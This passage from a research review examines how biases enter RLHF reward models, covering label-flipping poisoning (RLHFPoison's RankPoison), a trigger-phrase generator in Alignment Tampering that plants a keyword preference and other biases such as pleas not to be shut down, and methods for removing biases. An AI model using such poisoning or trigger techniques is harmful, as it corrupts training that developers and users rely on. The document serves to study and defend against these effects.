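Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, planted a preference for longer responses in a dataset of about 330,000 pairs labeled for safety. They flipped 5% of the labels, all in pairs where the shorter response had won. They chose these pairs either at random or, in a method they call RankPoison, by picking pairs whose responses had similar safety scores but very different lengths. They then trained reward models from LLaMA-7B and used them to train policies.

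| Training labels | Reward model ranks longer response higher | Reward model ranks safer response higher | Average length of policy's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41.5% | 69.9% | 63 tokens |
| 5% flipped, random pairs | 46.1% | 69.9% | 74 tokens |
| 5% flipped, RankPoison | 50.2% | 69.0% | 86 tokens |

The RankPoison policy gave a longer answer than the original policy on 73% of prompts. With 1% of labels flipped, neither version lengthened more than half of the answers.

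Flipping about 16,500 labels moved the reward model from preferring shorter responses to having no preference, a modest effect for so many flips. In the formatting experiment, 500 added pairs were enough to make a reward model choose bold text 88% of the time.

This doesn't show that length is hard to extract, because flipping 5% of labels plants only a weak preference when nearly every pair differs in length. If the longer response originally won 42% of the time, which is close to how often the original model ranked it higher, flipping 5% of labels would raise this to 47%. That adds 0.20 to the log-odds, but the shorter response still wins more often.

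Wang and colleagues also flipped 5% of labels in favor of exclamation marks, and the frequency of exclamation marks in the policy's answers rose from 1.7% to 76.3%. Most of the contrast with length could come from predictivity, rather than from exclamation marks being an easier, one-token feature. Suppose that only 12% of pairs differ in exclamation marks, and that the response with more of them originally wins half of those. After the flips, it wins 11 times for every loss, so the planted strength is 2.4, twelve times that for length.

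The difference between the two versions of the length experiment is more informative. Both added the same number of wins for longer responses, but RankPoison moved the reward model's rankings almost twice as far, by 8.7 percentage points against 4.5. Length is graded, and in a model that rewards each extra word equally, a pair changes the weight on length by an amount proportional to

remaining error × difference in length

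A pair that differs by 200 words therefore has ten times the effect of one that differs by 20, if the errors are equal. To describe what was planted for a graded feature, the experimenter has to report both the direction rate and how large the differences were on each side.

Length is also tied to content. When Wang and colleagues dropped the requirement that the two responses have similar safety scores, the policy's answers grew to 116 tokens, but the reward model's safety accuracy fell to 65.8%. Adding a fixed phrase to a response doesn't involve this trade-off.

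The backbone also seems to have mattered. Flipping labels in the same way raised the share of pairs in which the longer response ranked higher from 42.2% to 49.9% with LLaMA-13B, but only from 39.0% to 40.2% with OPT-6.7B, an older model from Meta. Wang and colleagues warn that OPT learned the safety task poorly in general, so its weak response may not be specific to length.

### What to expect from markers and from length

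Learning speed alone shouldn't amplify a marker added at random after labeling. The marker's best weight is the same however well the model judges quality, so learning it first doesn't inflate it. In the example with an easy and a hard feature, by contrast, the two were correlated for reasons other than the labels. An obvious phrase should therefore end up close to its planted strength, while an obscure marker, like an even number of sentences, should end up weaker if training stops early. The bias that Hermann and colleagues found in nonlinear networks could still push an obvious phrase above its planted strength, but they tested correlations of 0.4 to 0.8 within each class, and the correlation for a randomly added marker is zero.

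Length is a better candidate for amplification. Longer responses often contain more of what raters want, and length is probably easier to extract than usefulness. The reward model can therefore use length as a proxy until it learns to judge usefulness, as happened with the easy feature in the table. Wang and colleagues compared reward models trained for one, two or three passes, and the one trained for a single pass ranked longer responses higher most often, which fits this explanation. But the policy trained against that model gave the shortest answers of the three, so the evidence is mixed.

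The formatting experiment comes closest to comparing two features at equal planted doses in a reward model, and there bold text overtook lists only at the highest dose they shared. A stronger test would plant several markers, such as an opening phrase, a word in the middle of the response, and an even number of sentences, at the same prevalence and direction rate. Before training, the experimenter would measure how easily a small classifier can detect each marker from the backbone's representations, as Cruz and colleagues did. If availability explains the differences, the markers that are easiest to detect should have the steepest lines in a plot of mean reward gap against planted strength. With more pairs from the same source, the slopes for obscure markers should move closer to 1. The planted preference would remain, since more data from the same distribution doesn't remove a bias in that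 distribution, as *Selective Tie Learning* points out.

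## Can a reward model learn a bias that no rater holds?

A reward model can learn to favor a feature that its rater ignores or even dislikes, as long as the better responses tend to have that feature. Experimenters test this by changing the responses and not the rater. They make sure that good responses contain a marker and poor ones lack it, then ask the rater to judge only quality. Nearly all the preferred responses then contain the marker, even though every label is an honest judgment of quality.

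When the marker is correlated with quality in the responses themselves, it doesn't help predict which response won once the quality of both is known. The planted strength is zero, and a faithful copy of the rater would give the marker no weight. Adding a marker after labeling is different because the marked response is then more likely to have won at any given quality gap.

### A language model whose good answers mention "AI"

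In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee built a response generator of this kind. They took prompts from HH-RLHF, a public set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and had GPT-4.1-mini write two kinds of answer. Both opened with a short, useless sentence. One then continued with accurate, safe content and used the word "AI" in every sentence. The other told the user to do something harmful, without any warning.

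They fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-7B on these answers in two stages. In the first, prompts containing the phrase "can you" came with good answers that used the keyword, and other prompts came with poor answers that didn't. In the second, all the prompts contained "can you", and half came with the good answers and half with the poor ones. The phrase works as a trigger, like the cues in the data-poisoning experiments. After both stages, the model used the keyword in 42.4% of its answers to prompts with the phrase and 11.8% of its answers to other prompts.

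The rater, GPT-4.1, ranked four responses to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness, harmlessness and similar criteria, and the best and worst became the preference pair. In a separate check on pairs with similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the version without the keyword 79.4% of the time, so its bias, if any, was against the keyword.

| Which response mentions "AI" | GPT-4.1's pairs | Human survey |
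|---|---|---|
| Only the better one | 41.21% | 36.05% |
| Only the worse one | 0.12% | 1.31% |
| Both | 3.12% | 4.23% |
| Neither | 55.55% | 58.41% |

Under GPT-4.1's labels, responses with the keyword won about 2,110 pairs and lost 6, a direction rate of 99.7%. Pairing the best of four responses with the worst strengthened this pattern. On a separate set of prompts, the keyword appeared in about 19% of the generator's responses, but in 44% of the chosen ones and 3% of the rejected ones.

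In the survey, 20 people each picked the best and worst responses to 50 prompts. Their direction rate was 96.5%, so people rank these responses much as GPT-4.1 does. But the survey didn't include matched pairs, so it can't show whether people also dislike the keyword.

Hahm and colleagues trained a reward model on GPT-4.1's pairs and tested it on 1,000 new prompts, each with two similar answers, one of which used the keyword often. The reward model scored the keyword version higher 76.9% of the time, with an average reward of 5.84 against 5.23. Its preference is therefore the opposite of the rater's. Four reward models from other developers preferred the version without the keyword, so this preference doesn't seem to come from the test pairs themselves.

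The mean gap of 0.61 is small compared with the differences in quality. Among the generator's own answers, the reward model scored those with the keyword 8.48 higher than those without it. If the keyword raises the score by the same amount in both settings, it accounts for about 7% of that difference, and the reward model mostly learned to recognize better answers.

### Why the keyword gets any credit

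The earlier proof showed that training can't always separate quality from a feature correlated with it, but it doesn't explain why the feature gets a positive weight. A simple linear model gives one reason. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of quality and the keyword, with both weights starting at zero. Suppose also that whenever only one response has the keyword, that response wins and leads by 3 on quality and 1 on the keyword. Each training step on such a pair then raises the two weights in a ratio of 3 to 1. When the reward gap reaches 5, quality contributes 4.5 and the keyword 0.5.

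Pairs without the keyword raise only the weight on quality. This reduces the remaining error, which slows the growth of the keyword's weight. That weight falls only on pairs where the response containing the keyword loses, and the dataset has six of those.

Another reason applies even to an ideal learner that can't measure quality exactly. Suppose quality and the feature each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ, and the reward model's reading of quality has a random error with variance s. The best linear estimate of true quality gives the feature a weight of

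ρs / (1 + s − ρ²)

and the reading of quality a weight of (1 − ρ²) / (1 + s − ρ²). With a correlation of 0.6, the weights are:

| Error variance s | Weight on quality reading | Weight on feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

In the last row, the reward model gives the feature almost as much weight as its quality reading, although the rater ignores the feature. The feature is useful evidence of quality, which the model measures imprecisely. More pairs would help only if they enabled the model to measure quality more accurately.

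*Selective Tie Learning* summarizes the theoretical work on spurious features in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger et al., 2026). *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (Thornley, Semendinger and Moya, 2026) adds that a model can learn to rely on such features even with unlimited data and no faulty labels.

A reward model trained on enough data recovers the true reward gaps under the ideal conditions that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe, but practical training rarely meets those conditions.

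The post by Thornley and colleagues describes a test in which a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, chooses between two hotels. In the training data, relevant facts like a hotel's rating were correlated with irrelevant ones like its street number. After ordinary DPO training, the model did poorly on hotels where the correlation was missing or reversed. It did much better when the training data also included ties, which are pairs of equally good options that differ only in the irrelevant features. Each option in a tie wins half the time, so the ties add the missing examples in which an option loses despite having the irrelevant feature that usually goes with winning.

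### Changing one condition at a time

Hahm and colleagues built other generators and repeated the procedure to check that the link between keyword and quality was the cause. They measured the result with best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward.

| Generator | Keyword only in chosen | Keyword only in rejected | Keyword rate, N = 1 | Keyword rate, N = 16 |
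|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong link to quality | 41.21% | 0.12% | 20% | 60% |
| Weak link | 22.56% | 0.66% | 11.0% | 33.2% |
| Negligible link | 5.74% | 9.21% | not given | no increase |
| Strong link, no trigger phrase | not given | not given | 45.4% | 97.2% |
| Strong link, Llama-3.1-8B | not given | not given | 24.4% | 78.2% |

For the weak link, GPT-4.1-mini rewrote the poor answers to include the keyword and be only slightly better. For example, both versions of an answer might suggest something risky, with the keyword version a little less harmful. "Weak" refers to this small gap in quality. The response with the keyword still won 97% of the pairs in which only one response had it, and a small advantage is enough for a reward model to learn the bias if it nearly always favors the keyword.

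When the link between the keyword and quality was negligible, both kinds of answer were of similar, middling quality. The direction rate dropped to 38%, which fits the rater's dislike of the keyword, and best-of-N no longer favored it. This is the best evidence that the link to quality drives the effect. However, this result only covers which responses best-of-N selects. A matched-pair test would show more directly whether this reward model still rewarded the keyword.

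The generator without a trigger phrase skipped the first stage of training. It used the keyword in about half its answers whether or not the prompt contained "can you", so the effect doesn't need a hidden trigger.

It also appeared when the strong-link generator answered prompts from three other datasets. The keyword was in only the chosen response in 30% of the pairs from HelpSteer and UltraFeedback and 38% of those from PKU-SafeRLHF, and in only the rejected response in at most 1.3%. *Alignment Tampering* attributes this to "can you" appearing naturally in these datasets, but only 4% to 12% of their prompts contain the phrase, so that can't be the main reason. A better explanation is that the generator uses the keyword in 11.8% of its answers to prompts without the phrase. At that rate, with four independent draws per prompt, about 39% of prompts would have at least one answer with the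 keyword.

Nine other biases gave similar results, including promotion of Tesla, claims that women are superior to men, and pleas not to be shut down. But the check for the rater's own preference covered only the keyword. GPT-4.1 may have favored some of the other features, such as asking the user for more information, so the keyword gives the clearest evidence that a reward model can learn a bias its rater doesn't hold.

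### Reward models that dislike the keyword still select it

Hahm and colleagues also ran best-of-N with the four reward models from other developers, none of which had been trained on the tainted pairs. The share of selected responses containing the keyword still rose with N. The table shows the keyword's average effect on reward in two settings. The reward models use different scales, so values can be compared only within a row.

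| Reward model | Keyword version minus matched version | Generator's keyword answers minus its other answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the tainted pairs | +0.61 | +8.48 |
| Skywork-Reward | −4.52 | +31.06 |
| SARM | −0.03 | +0.09 |
| URM | −1.57 | +6.54 |
| QRM | −0.36 | +1.02 |

Skywork-Reward subtracts about 4.5 points for the keyword "AI", but it scores the generator's answers with the keyword 31 points higher than those without it because they are much better. Best-of-N can choose only among the answers the generator produces, so when nearly every good answer mentions "AI", even a reward model that scored quality perfectly would select answers with the keyword more often as N grows.

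A rising keyword rate in these tests therefore doesn't prove that the keyword raises the reward model's scores. Neither does the increase from 19% to 100% during reinforcement learning on this generator.

To separate the two causes, Hahm and colleagues used policies in which the keyword had no link to quality. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on 10,000 ordinary chat examples and confirmed that best-of-N with SARM didn't raise their keyword rates. They then trained reward models on the tainted pairs and used those reward models to train the clean policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. By the checkpoint with the best answers, the keyword rate had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% for Qwen and from 11.0% to 15.0% for Llama.

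If those rates come from 500 prompts, like the paper's other evaluations, each difference has a standard error of about 2 points, so the rise for Qwen is clear and the rise for Llama is borderline. A matching run with untainted pairs would show whether PPO raises the rate by itself. Still, the results suggest that tainted labels can pass a bias on to a clean policy, and that much of the rise to 100% came from the original generator's link between keyword and quality.

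In another test, tainted pairs made up 0%, 3% or 5% of a dataset otherwise taken from HH-RLHF. Best-of-N began to favor the keyword at 5%, about as strongly as with the original dataset. If the mixtures had 5,120 pairs each, 5% would be 256 pairs, close to the numbers that produced a bias toward bold text. But if the original generator supplied the candidates, the reward model might have learned from the tainted pairs only to recognize that generator's harmful answers. Matched pairs at each percentage would show whether it had learned the keyword.

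### Perfect labels in robot simulations

Simulated robots allow a stricter test because a known formula can supply every label, so no rater's tastes can influence them. The reward model misused a relevant variable, the position of the spoon, in the feeding experiment by Tien and colleagues, and relied on irrelevant variables in their Reacher task.

Reacher is a two-jointed arm that has to touch a target. Its true reward depends only on distance and effort, but the reward model's input also included the angles and speeds of the joints. The recorded runs came from an expert controller with varying amounts of random movement, and in these runs high speed happened to be slightly correlated with high reward. The reward model predicted 96.6% of held-out labels correctly, but an arm trained on it folded up and spun as fast as it could. The learned reward was 45.0 for the spinning arm and 3.4 for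 an arm trained on the true formula, so a poor learning algorithm wasn't to blame. The spinning arm did worse on the true reward, with −42.7 compared with −5.6 for the other arm.

A slight weight on speed does little harm within the recorded runs, where speeds stay moderate. The trained arm could go far beyond those speeds and collect reward that no held-out comparison had tested. More comparisons helped little, either here or in a harder task in which a robot had to scratch an itch:

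| Comparisons | Reacher: accuracy | Reacher: success | Itch: accuracy | Itch: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 93.9% | 4% | 86.9% | 0% |
| 7,140 | 96.2% | 5% | 91.8% | 0.3% |
| 52,326 | 96.6% | 10% | 92.8% | 1.3% |
| True formula | n/a | 83% | n/a | 97% |

Removing the irrelevant variables from the input greatly improved results on Reacher. Half Cheetah, a simulated running animal, was a partial exception to the pattern. With 7,140 or more comparisons, its reward model no longer clearly scored the policy trained on it above the expert's, perhaps because the true reward depended almost entirely on forward speed.

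These correlations came from the way Tien and colleagues recorded the runs, rather than being planted. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) planted one directly in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*. A simulated robot handled one of two cubes, and the label always favored the run with the larger cube. In each task, the larger cube was always the same color during training. They then swapped the colors and measured how often the reward model, given either numerical descriptions of the scene or camera images, still preferred the larger cube.

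| Task | Numbers, original colors | Numbers, swapped | Images, original colors | Images, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 98.0% | 54.0% | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Push | 100% | 98.7% | 100% | 61.0% |
| Place | 100% | 83.0% | 98.0% | 46.0% |
| Pull | 100% | 86.7% | 100% | 5.3% |

The labeling rule was the same in every column. With images as input, the Pull model scored the smaller cube higher in about 95% of the swapped comparisons, so it was relying on color. Color is probably easier than size to extract from an image, which would fit the effect of availability in classifiers.

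Hwang and colleagues also added a verbal reason to each label, such as "the cube is larger", and trained the reward model to base its preference on the part of its representation that matched those words. For models trained on images from all four tasks together, this raised accuracy on the swapped Pick task from 53% to 96%.

### Less artificial correlations

Some preference datasets create a similar problem without any deliberate planting. In one cheap recipe, a larger language model writes all the chosen responses and a smaller one all the rejected ones, so nobody has to judge them. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, point out that any difference in style between the two models then predicts the label. If the larger model shows a feature in a share p of its responses and the smaller one in a share q, guessing the winner from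 that feature alone is right with probability

1/2 + |p − q| / 2

For example, if the larger model uses bold text in 70% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, guessing which model wrote an answer from whether it has bold text is right 70% of the time. This is like planting a marker with a separate random draw for each response, except that the rates depend on how often each model already uses bold text.

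Answers from Qwen3-4B were longer than those from Qwen3-0.6B in 82% of pairs. In a dataset made with many models and a judge, the chosen response was longer in 55% of pairs. Two pairs of OLMo models had almost no length difference, but other features could still distinguish their responses. On math problems, Curci and colleagues trained a classifier to tell chosen from rejected responses by formatting alone. It scored a random chosen response above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of generators and 100% of the time for another.

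Policies trained with DPO on single-pair data fit their labels better than policies trained on the mixed dataset, but they did worse on benchmarks. Curci and colleagues didn't alter the style features and retrain, so the link between the two findings is indirect.

Reward models can also show a political lean whose cause is unknown. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using four datasets and three sizes of backbone. They then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. The left-leaning statements got higher rewards on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and size. The training data had very little political content, and the researchers had removed what they found. Using a simple model that counted short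 word sequences, they found that style might explain the result for one dataset but not for the other three. The lean could come from a link between truth and politics in the backbone's pretraining text, or from a left lean already present in the backbone.

*Alignment Tampering* shows that a bias in a reward model does not prove that its raters share it, even when the labels and the feature are strongly correlated. GPT-4.1's judgments on matched pairs suggest that the bias came from the generator and could be fixed by adding good answers without the keyword. Someone who looked only at the tainted labels and the resulting reward model would conclude that GPT-4.1 prefers responses about AI, and might try to fix this by rewriting its instructions. The paper leaves open whether ordinary training produces a link between quality and an unwanted feature as tight as the one engineered for the experiment.

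## What happens when a real bias is taken out of the labels?

Removing a real bias from the labels usually weakens it in the reward model, but often causes other problems. When experimenters deleted every training pair that contained bold text or a list, the reward model went from preferring these formats in about 90% of test pairs to about 50%, but it also got worse at ordinary comparisons. Methods that keep more of the data can overcorrect, leaving the reward model with a weaker preference for a feature than people have.

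### Deleting every pair with the feature

Zhang and colleagues trained one reward model on their UltraFeedback pairs with all formatting left in. They then deleted every pair in which either response used bold text or a list, which removed 57% of the data, and trained a second reward model on the rest.

| Test | All pairs | Bold and list pairs deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers bold | 89.0% | 49.0% |
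| Prefers lists | 92.5% | 52.5% |
| RewardBench, chat | 98.3% | 92.2% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 71.4% | 64.4% |
| RewardBench, safety | 83.1% | 75.5% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 85.1% | 81.4% |

The RewardBench scores exclude comparisons in which only one response has the format, so the losses don't arise because the model can no longer guess the winner from formatting. Zhang and colleagues attribute them to the smaller dataset. That is plausible, but training a reward model on a random 43% of the pairs would show how much of the loss comes from size alone. The deleted pairs may also have been unusual, since chatbots tend to use lists in longer and more detailed answers.

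Lists account for nearly all of the deletions. Fewer than 2% of responses contain bold text, and lists are about 20 times as common, so deleting only the pairs with bold text would cost at most 4% of the data. Deletion is a reasonable method for a rare feature and a poor one for a common feature. (Zhang and colleagues also brought both win rates close to 50% without deleting anything, by changing the training objective.)

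Zhang and colleagues' dose experiment also started from a stripped dataset, and the reward model trained on it still preferred bold text in 57.5% of test pairs. They conclude that deletion doesn't fully remove the bias, but the evidence for this is weak. With 200 test pairs, the standard error is 3.5 points, so 57.5% is only about two standard errors above 50%. It is also one of four win rates from the two stripped datasets, and the others were 51%, 49% and 52.5%. If the true rate were 50% every time, there would still be about a one in eight chance that at least one of the four would be at least 7.5 points from 50%.

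If the 57.5% is real, lists might explain it. The published description doesn't specify whether pairs with lists were also removed from the baseline for bold text. If they weren't, a preference for lists could have led to a preference for bold text, because chatbots often bold the first words of a list item. The backbone is another possible explanation, since Llama-3-8B-Instruct itself writes a lot of bold text. But the same backbone gave 49% in the other run, so it can't be the whole explanation.

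Once deletion leaves no pair with bold text, the labels also provide no evidence for or against it, so the feature's weight depends on the backbone and on what the model learned about similar features. A win rate near 50% then means these other influences happened to be roughly neutral.

### Balancing wins and losses

Balancing deletes only the surplus of pairs in which the response with the feature won. Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs by their difference in length, in steps of 10 tokens. For example, if pairs whose chosen response was about 20 tokens longer outnumbered pairs whose chosen response was about 20 tokens shorter, they randomly dropped some of the first group until the numbers matched.

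This brings the direction rate to 50%, but it doesn't necessarily bring the weight on length to zero. Dropping a random share of the longer response's wins multiplies its odds of winning by the same factor at every level of quality. It works like adding a marker after labeling, in reverse:

new weight = old weight − logit(direction rate)

The old weight is the raters' preference for the longer response with quality held fixed. The result depends on why the longer response was winning:

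| Reason the longer response won more often | Direction rate | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters like length, and both responses are equally good | 73% | 1 | 0 |
| Raters like length, and quality differs by 2 in either direction | 61% | 1 | 0.55 |
| Raters ignore length, but the longer response is better by 2 in 70% of pairs and worse by 2 in the rest | 65% | 0 | −0.63 |

Balancing removes the right amount of bias only in the first case. When differences in quality hide part of the raters' preference for length, balancing removes too little. When length was only correlated with quality, balancing would make an ideal learner dislike length, although no rater did.

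Singhal and colleagues got three quite different results:

| Dataset | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, balanced | Length correlation, original | Length correlation, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 52.6% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack | 70% | 61.9% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 80% | 73.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

On WebGPT, the balanced reward model did little better than guessing, so its rewards may be uncorrelated with length only because it learned almost nothing. Stack is a clearer success, because the balanced model there still predicted 62% of labels correctly and its rewards no longer rose with length.

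On RLCD the correlation survived, and Singhal and colleagues suggest that the bias there is harder to remove. Their measurement can't confirm this because it correlates length and reward across natural responses rather than minimal pairs. RLCD responses average 45 tokens, compared with 169 in WebGPT and 236 in Stack. Among responses this short, a longer one may simply be more helpful, so a reward model with no bias toward length would still tend to rank it higher. The labels could also retain some bias toward length, as in the second row of the table of weights.

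Singhal and colleagues offer another explanation. Their reward models were confident on only a few pairs, mostly ones that the longer response had won, and the researchers suspect that these easy pairs have an outsized effect on training.

They tested a version of this idea by training new reward models on roughly the half of the data where the original model had low confidence. If the easy pairs were the main cause, the correlation with length should have fallen sharply on all three datasets. It fell from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack, but only from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD and from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT. Accuracy fell on all three. This suggests that easy pairs are probably part of the cause at most.

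A method that wasn't aimed at length did better. Singhal and colleagues added pairs in which a rejected response to the prompt beat a chosen response to an unrelated one. The correlation with length fell to between 0.35 and 0.43 on the three datasets, while accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. The method may have countered length by accident, because rejected responses tend to be shorter than chosen ones. The added pairs also reward relevance to the prompt, which gives the model something besides length to learn.

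### Adding pairs in which the feature loses

Adding counter-examples avoids throwing data away. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried this on four public reward models, all trained on the Skywork preference collection. They studied five features: length, list-style structure, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user too readily) and vagueness (making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

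They made their minimal pairs by rewriting twice, as in the RATE method. For vagueness, the three judges were researchers on the team, because the questions required knowledge of language-processing research.

The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. For jargon the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%, so the reward models didn't favor jargon overall but chose it more often than people did. Across the five features, the average correlation between having the feature and winning was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models. Ranking exaggerates a reward model's preferences, as explained earlier, but that can't explain why these models favor longer versions when people favor shorter ones. The mismatch on length therefore looks real, although the human judges weren't the people who labeled the training data.

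To repair the bias, the researchers took Skywork pairs in which neither response had the feature and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, keeping the chosen response as the winner. They made 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature. For structure and jargon, they also added 250 ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena, sampled to match how often the feature occurs in the training data. They then continued training the finished reward models on the new pairs for three passes, rather than retraining from the backbone.

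The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. Disagreement is the share of pairs on which the reward model and the majority of judges picked different versions.

| Feature | Change in win rate of the feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
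| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

On average, disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the gap between the reward models' win rates and people's fell from 20.5 points to 10. RewardBench scores hardly changed. Most of the improvement was in vagueness and jargon. The intervals are probably somewhat too wide, because they treat the results before and after as independent even though both come from the same test pairs.

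Before the repair, the reward models favored lists about as much as people did and favored flattery less, so there was little or no excess preference for structure or sycophancy to remove. The counter-examples lowered both preferences anyway, and disagreement appeared to rise, though by no more than chance could explain.

The design makes overshooting likely. In the counter-examples, the feature appears only in losing responses, which is equivalent to planting a dislike with a direction rate of 0%. No finite weight fits best, as with a marker that never loses, so the size of the correction depends on how long training lasts rather than on what people want. For jargon, the correction happened to end close to people's preferences, with a win rate of about 22% compared with their 21%.

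Disagreement can also show whether the reward models learned when people want a feature or just came to like it less in general. Let h be the share of pairs in which people prefer the version with the feature. If retraining changes the model's win rate by the same amount d on the pairs where people like the feature and the pairs where they don't, then

change in disagreement = (1 − 2h) × d

People preferred lists in roughly 90% of pairs and sycophancy in about half. With those values of h, a general shift in preference would change disagreement by −15.0 points for jargon, −5.0 for length, +7.9 for structure and zero for sycophancy. The reported changes, in the same order, are −17.0, −3.4, +4.7 and +3.8, all close to these predictions given the wide intervals. So the counter-examples seem to have reduced the models' general preference for these features without teaching them when a list or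 a longer answer is appropriate.

Correcting the biases together worked about as well as correcting them one at a time. With 500 counter-examples for each bias, the win rates fell to 45.2% for length, about 23% for jargon and 38.5% for vagueness, and the average RewardBench score dropped by about 0.9 points.

Something similar to the overshoot on lists appears in newer public reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models on grade-school math problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a wordy correct answer more than twice as long. An older model picked the correct answer over the incorrect one more often when the correct answer was wordy, while several newer models picked it less often. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for wordiness,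 and Fein and colleagues think this created the opposite bias. No one trained the same models without the curation, so this isn't a controlled result, but it is consistent with a one-sided correction overshooting.

### Making the feature uninformative

An experimenter can also attach a feature at random, so that it predicts nothing. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, did this with short statements of identity. They trained a reward model from Llama-2-7B on answers to legal questions from Reddit, using upvotes to determine which answer was preferred. When they added "I am a woman." to the start of an answer, the model preferred that version to the original 98.8% of the time. Adding the prefix to the worse of two answers cut the model's accuracy by 18 points.

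They then made three copies of each training pair and gave the two responses randomly chosen prefixes, regardless of which had won. This resembles the random-marker control for planted preferences. At any level of quality, each prefix wins as often as it loses, so an ideal learner gives it no weight. Unlike balancing, this method doesn't require knowing why the feature was winning. But it only works for features that a program can add without affecting quality, which rules out length and most other natural features.

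After this training, prefixes affected accuracy much less, and accuracy on unaltered pairs stayed about the same. Training with prefixes about race also reduced the effect of prefixes about gender. But the reward model now clearly preferred answers without a prefix. Kumar and colleagues see this as a sign that it recognizes unnecessary text. It could also be giving prefixed answers very slightly lower scores in nearly every pair, since a win rate doesn't depend on the size of the gap between scores. The small effect on accuracy supports this second explanation.

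### Changing the labels themselves

Flipping labels takes fewer changes than deleting pairs or adding counter-examples, because each flip turns a win into a loss. If the longer response wins 6,500 of 10,000 pairs, equalizing its wins and losses takes 3,000 deletions, 3,000 counter-examples or 1,500 flips.

But each flipped label may reward the worse response. Suppose again that raters ignore length and the longer response wins 65% of the time because it is usually better. Flipping the longer responses' wins at random until longer and shorter responses win equally often gives an ideal learner a weight of −0.78 on length and lowers its weight on quality from 1 to 0.76. Deleting wins instead gives a weight of −0.63 on length and leaves the weight on quality at 1. Flipping should do less damage if the experimenter picks pairs whose responses are about equally good.

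Shi and colleagues developed a way to choose preference pairs by what a reward model would learn from them. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes the reward model's internal activity using only a few of 16,384 features at a time. Many of these features correspond to something a person can recognize, such as content that promotes discrimination. The researchers identified the features that differed most between chosen and rejected responses and had GPT-4o rate how closely each related to safety. They kept 32 features and used them to score how strongly each pair favored the safer response.

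Their label flips weakened a real preference, though a desirable one. Flipping the 5% of pairs that most strongly favored safety cut the smaller model's safety score by about 21 points, while its chat score held up. Relabelling can therefore weaken one preference without much harm to others, at least when the pairs are well chosen.

To improve the reward model, Shi and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring pairs instead of flipping them. Many of these pairs presumably favored the less safe response.

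| Pairs deleted | 1B, lowest scores | 1B, random | 3B, lowest scores | 3B, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.3 | 92.3 | 94.9 | 94.9 |
| 2% | 93.1 | 92.6 | 95.4 | 94.6 |
| 4% | 94.2 | 93.0 | 96.5 | 94.3 |
| 10% | 93.4 | 91.2 | 95.8 | 94.1 |

Shi and colleagues found that targeted deletion scored a little over one point higher than random deletion on the safety part of RewardBench, averaged across all doses. That part has only 740 comparisons, so a single score has a standard error of nearly one point. But targeted deletion did better at every dose for both models, so a small benefit is likely. Gains peaked at the 4% dose, and Shi and colleagues suggest that larger deletions also removed rare borderline cases that the model needed.

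This leaves a gap in the evidence on relabelling, because the flips were meant to do harm and the improvements came from deletion. A direct test would flip labels against a natural bias like length, using pairs of nearly equal quality, and measure the bias and accuracy of the retrained model.

### When another bias takes its place

Correcting some biases can strengthen others. Zhang and colleagues tested FsfairX, a public reward model, and OffsetBias, a version of it that other researchers had trained on data designed to counter several biases, but not formatting biases. The win rate for responses with an affirmative opening fell from 59.5% to 30.5%, and the rate for those with bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%. But the rate for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%, too large a change to attribute to chance in a sample of 200 test pairs. The new data could have favored lists directly, so the rise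 doesn't prove that the model came to favor lists more because its other biases were reduced.

Lamparth and colleagues call such a shift reward bias substitution. It can happen inside the reward model when a method prevents the model from using a feature that the labels still favor. In the Chatbot Arena regression described earlier, for example, leaving out length more than tripled the weight on lists, because lists partly stood in for length. Balancing shouldn't have this effect on an ideal learner, since it changes the odds only according to length and doesn't change the best weights on other features.

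Substitution can also happen when the reward model's other weights stay the same, because a policy that can no longer earn reward from one feature looks for it elsewhere. Lamparth and colleagues demonstrated this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a Skywork reward model and subtracting a penalty for each token. They used three penalty strengths, including zero, with four seeds each. From no penalty to the strongest, they found:

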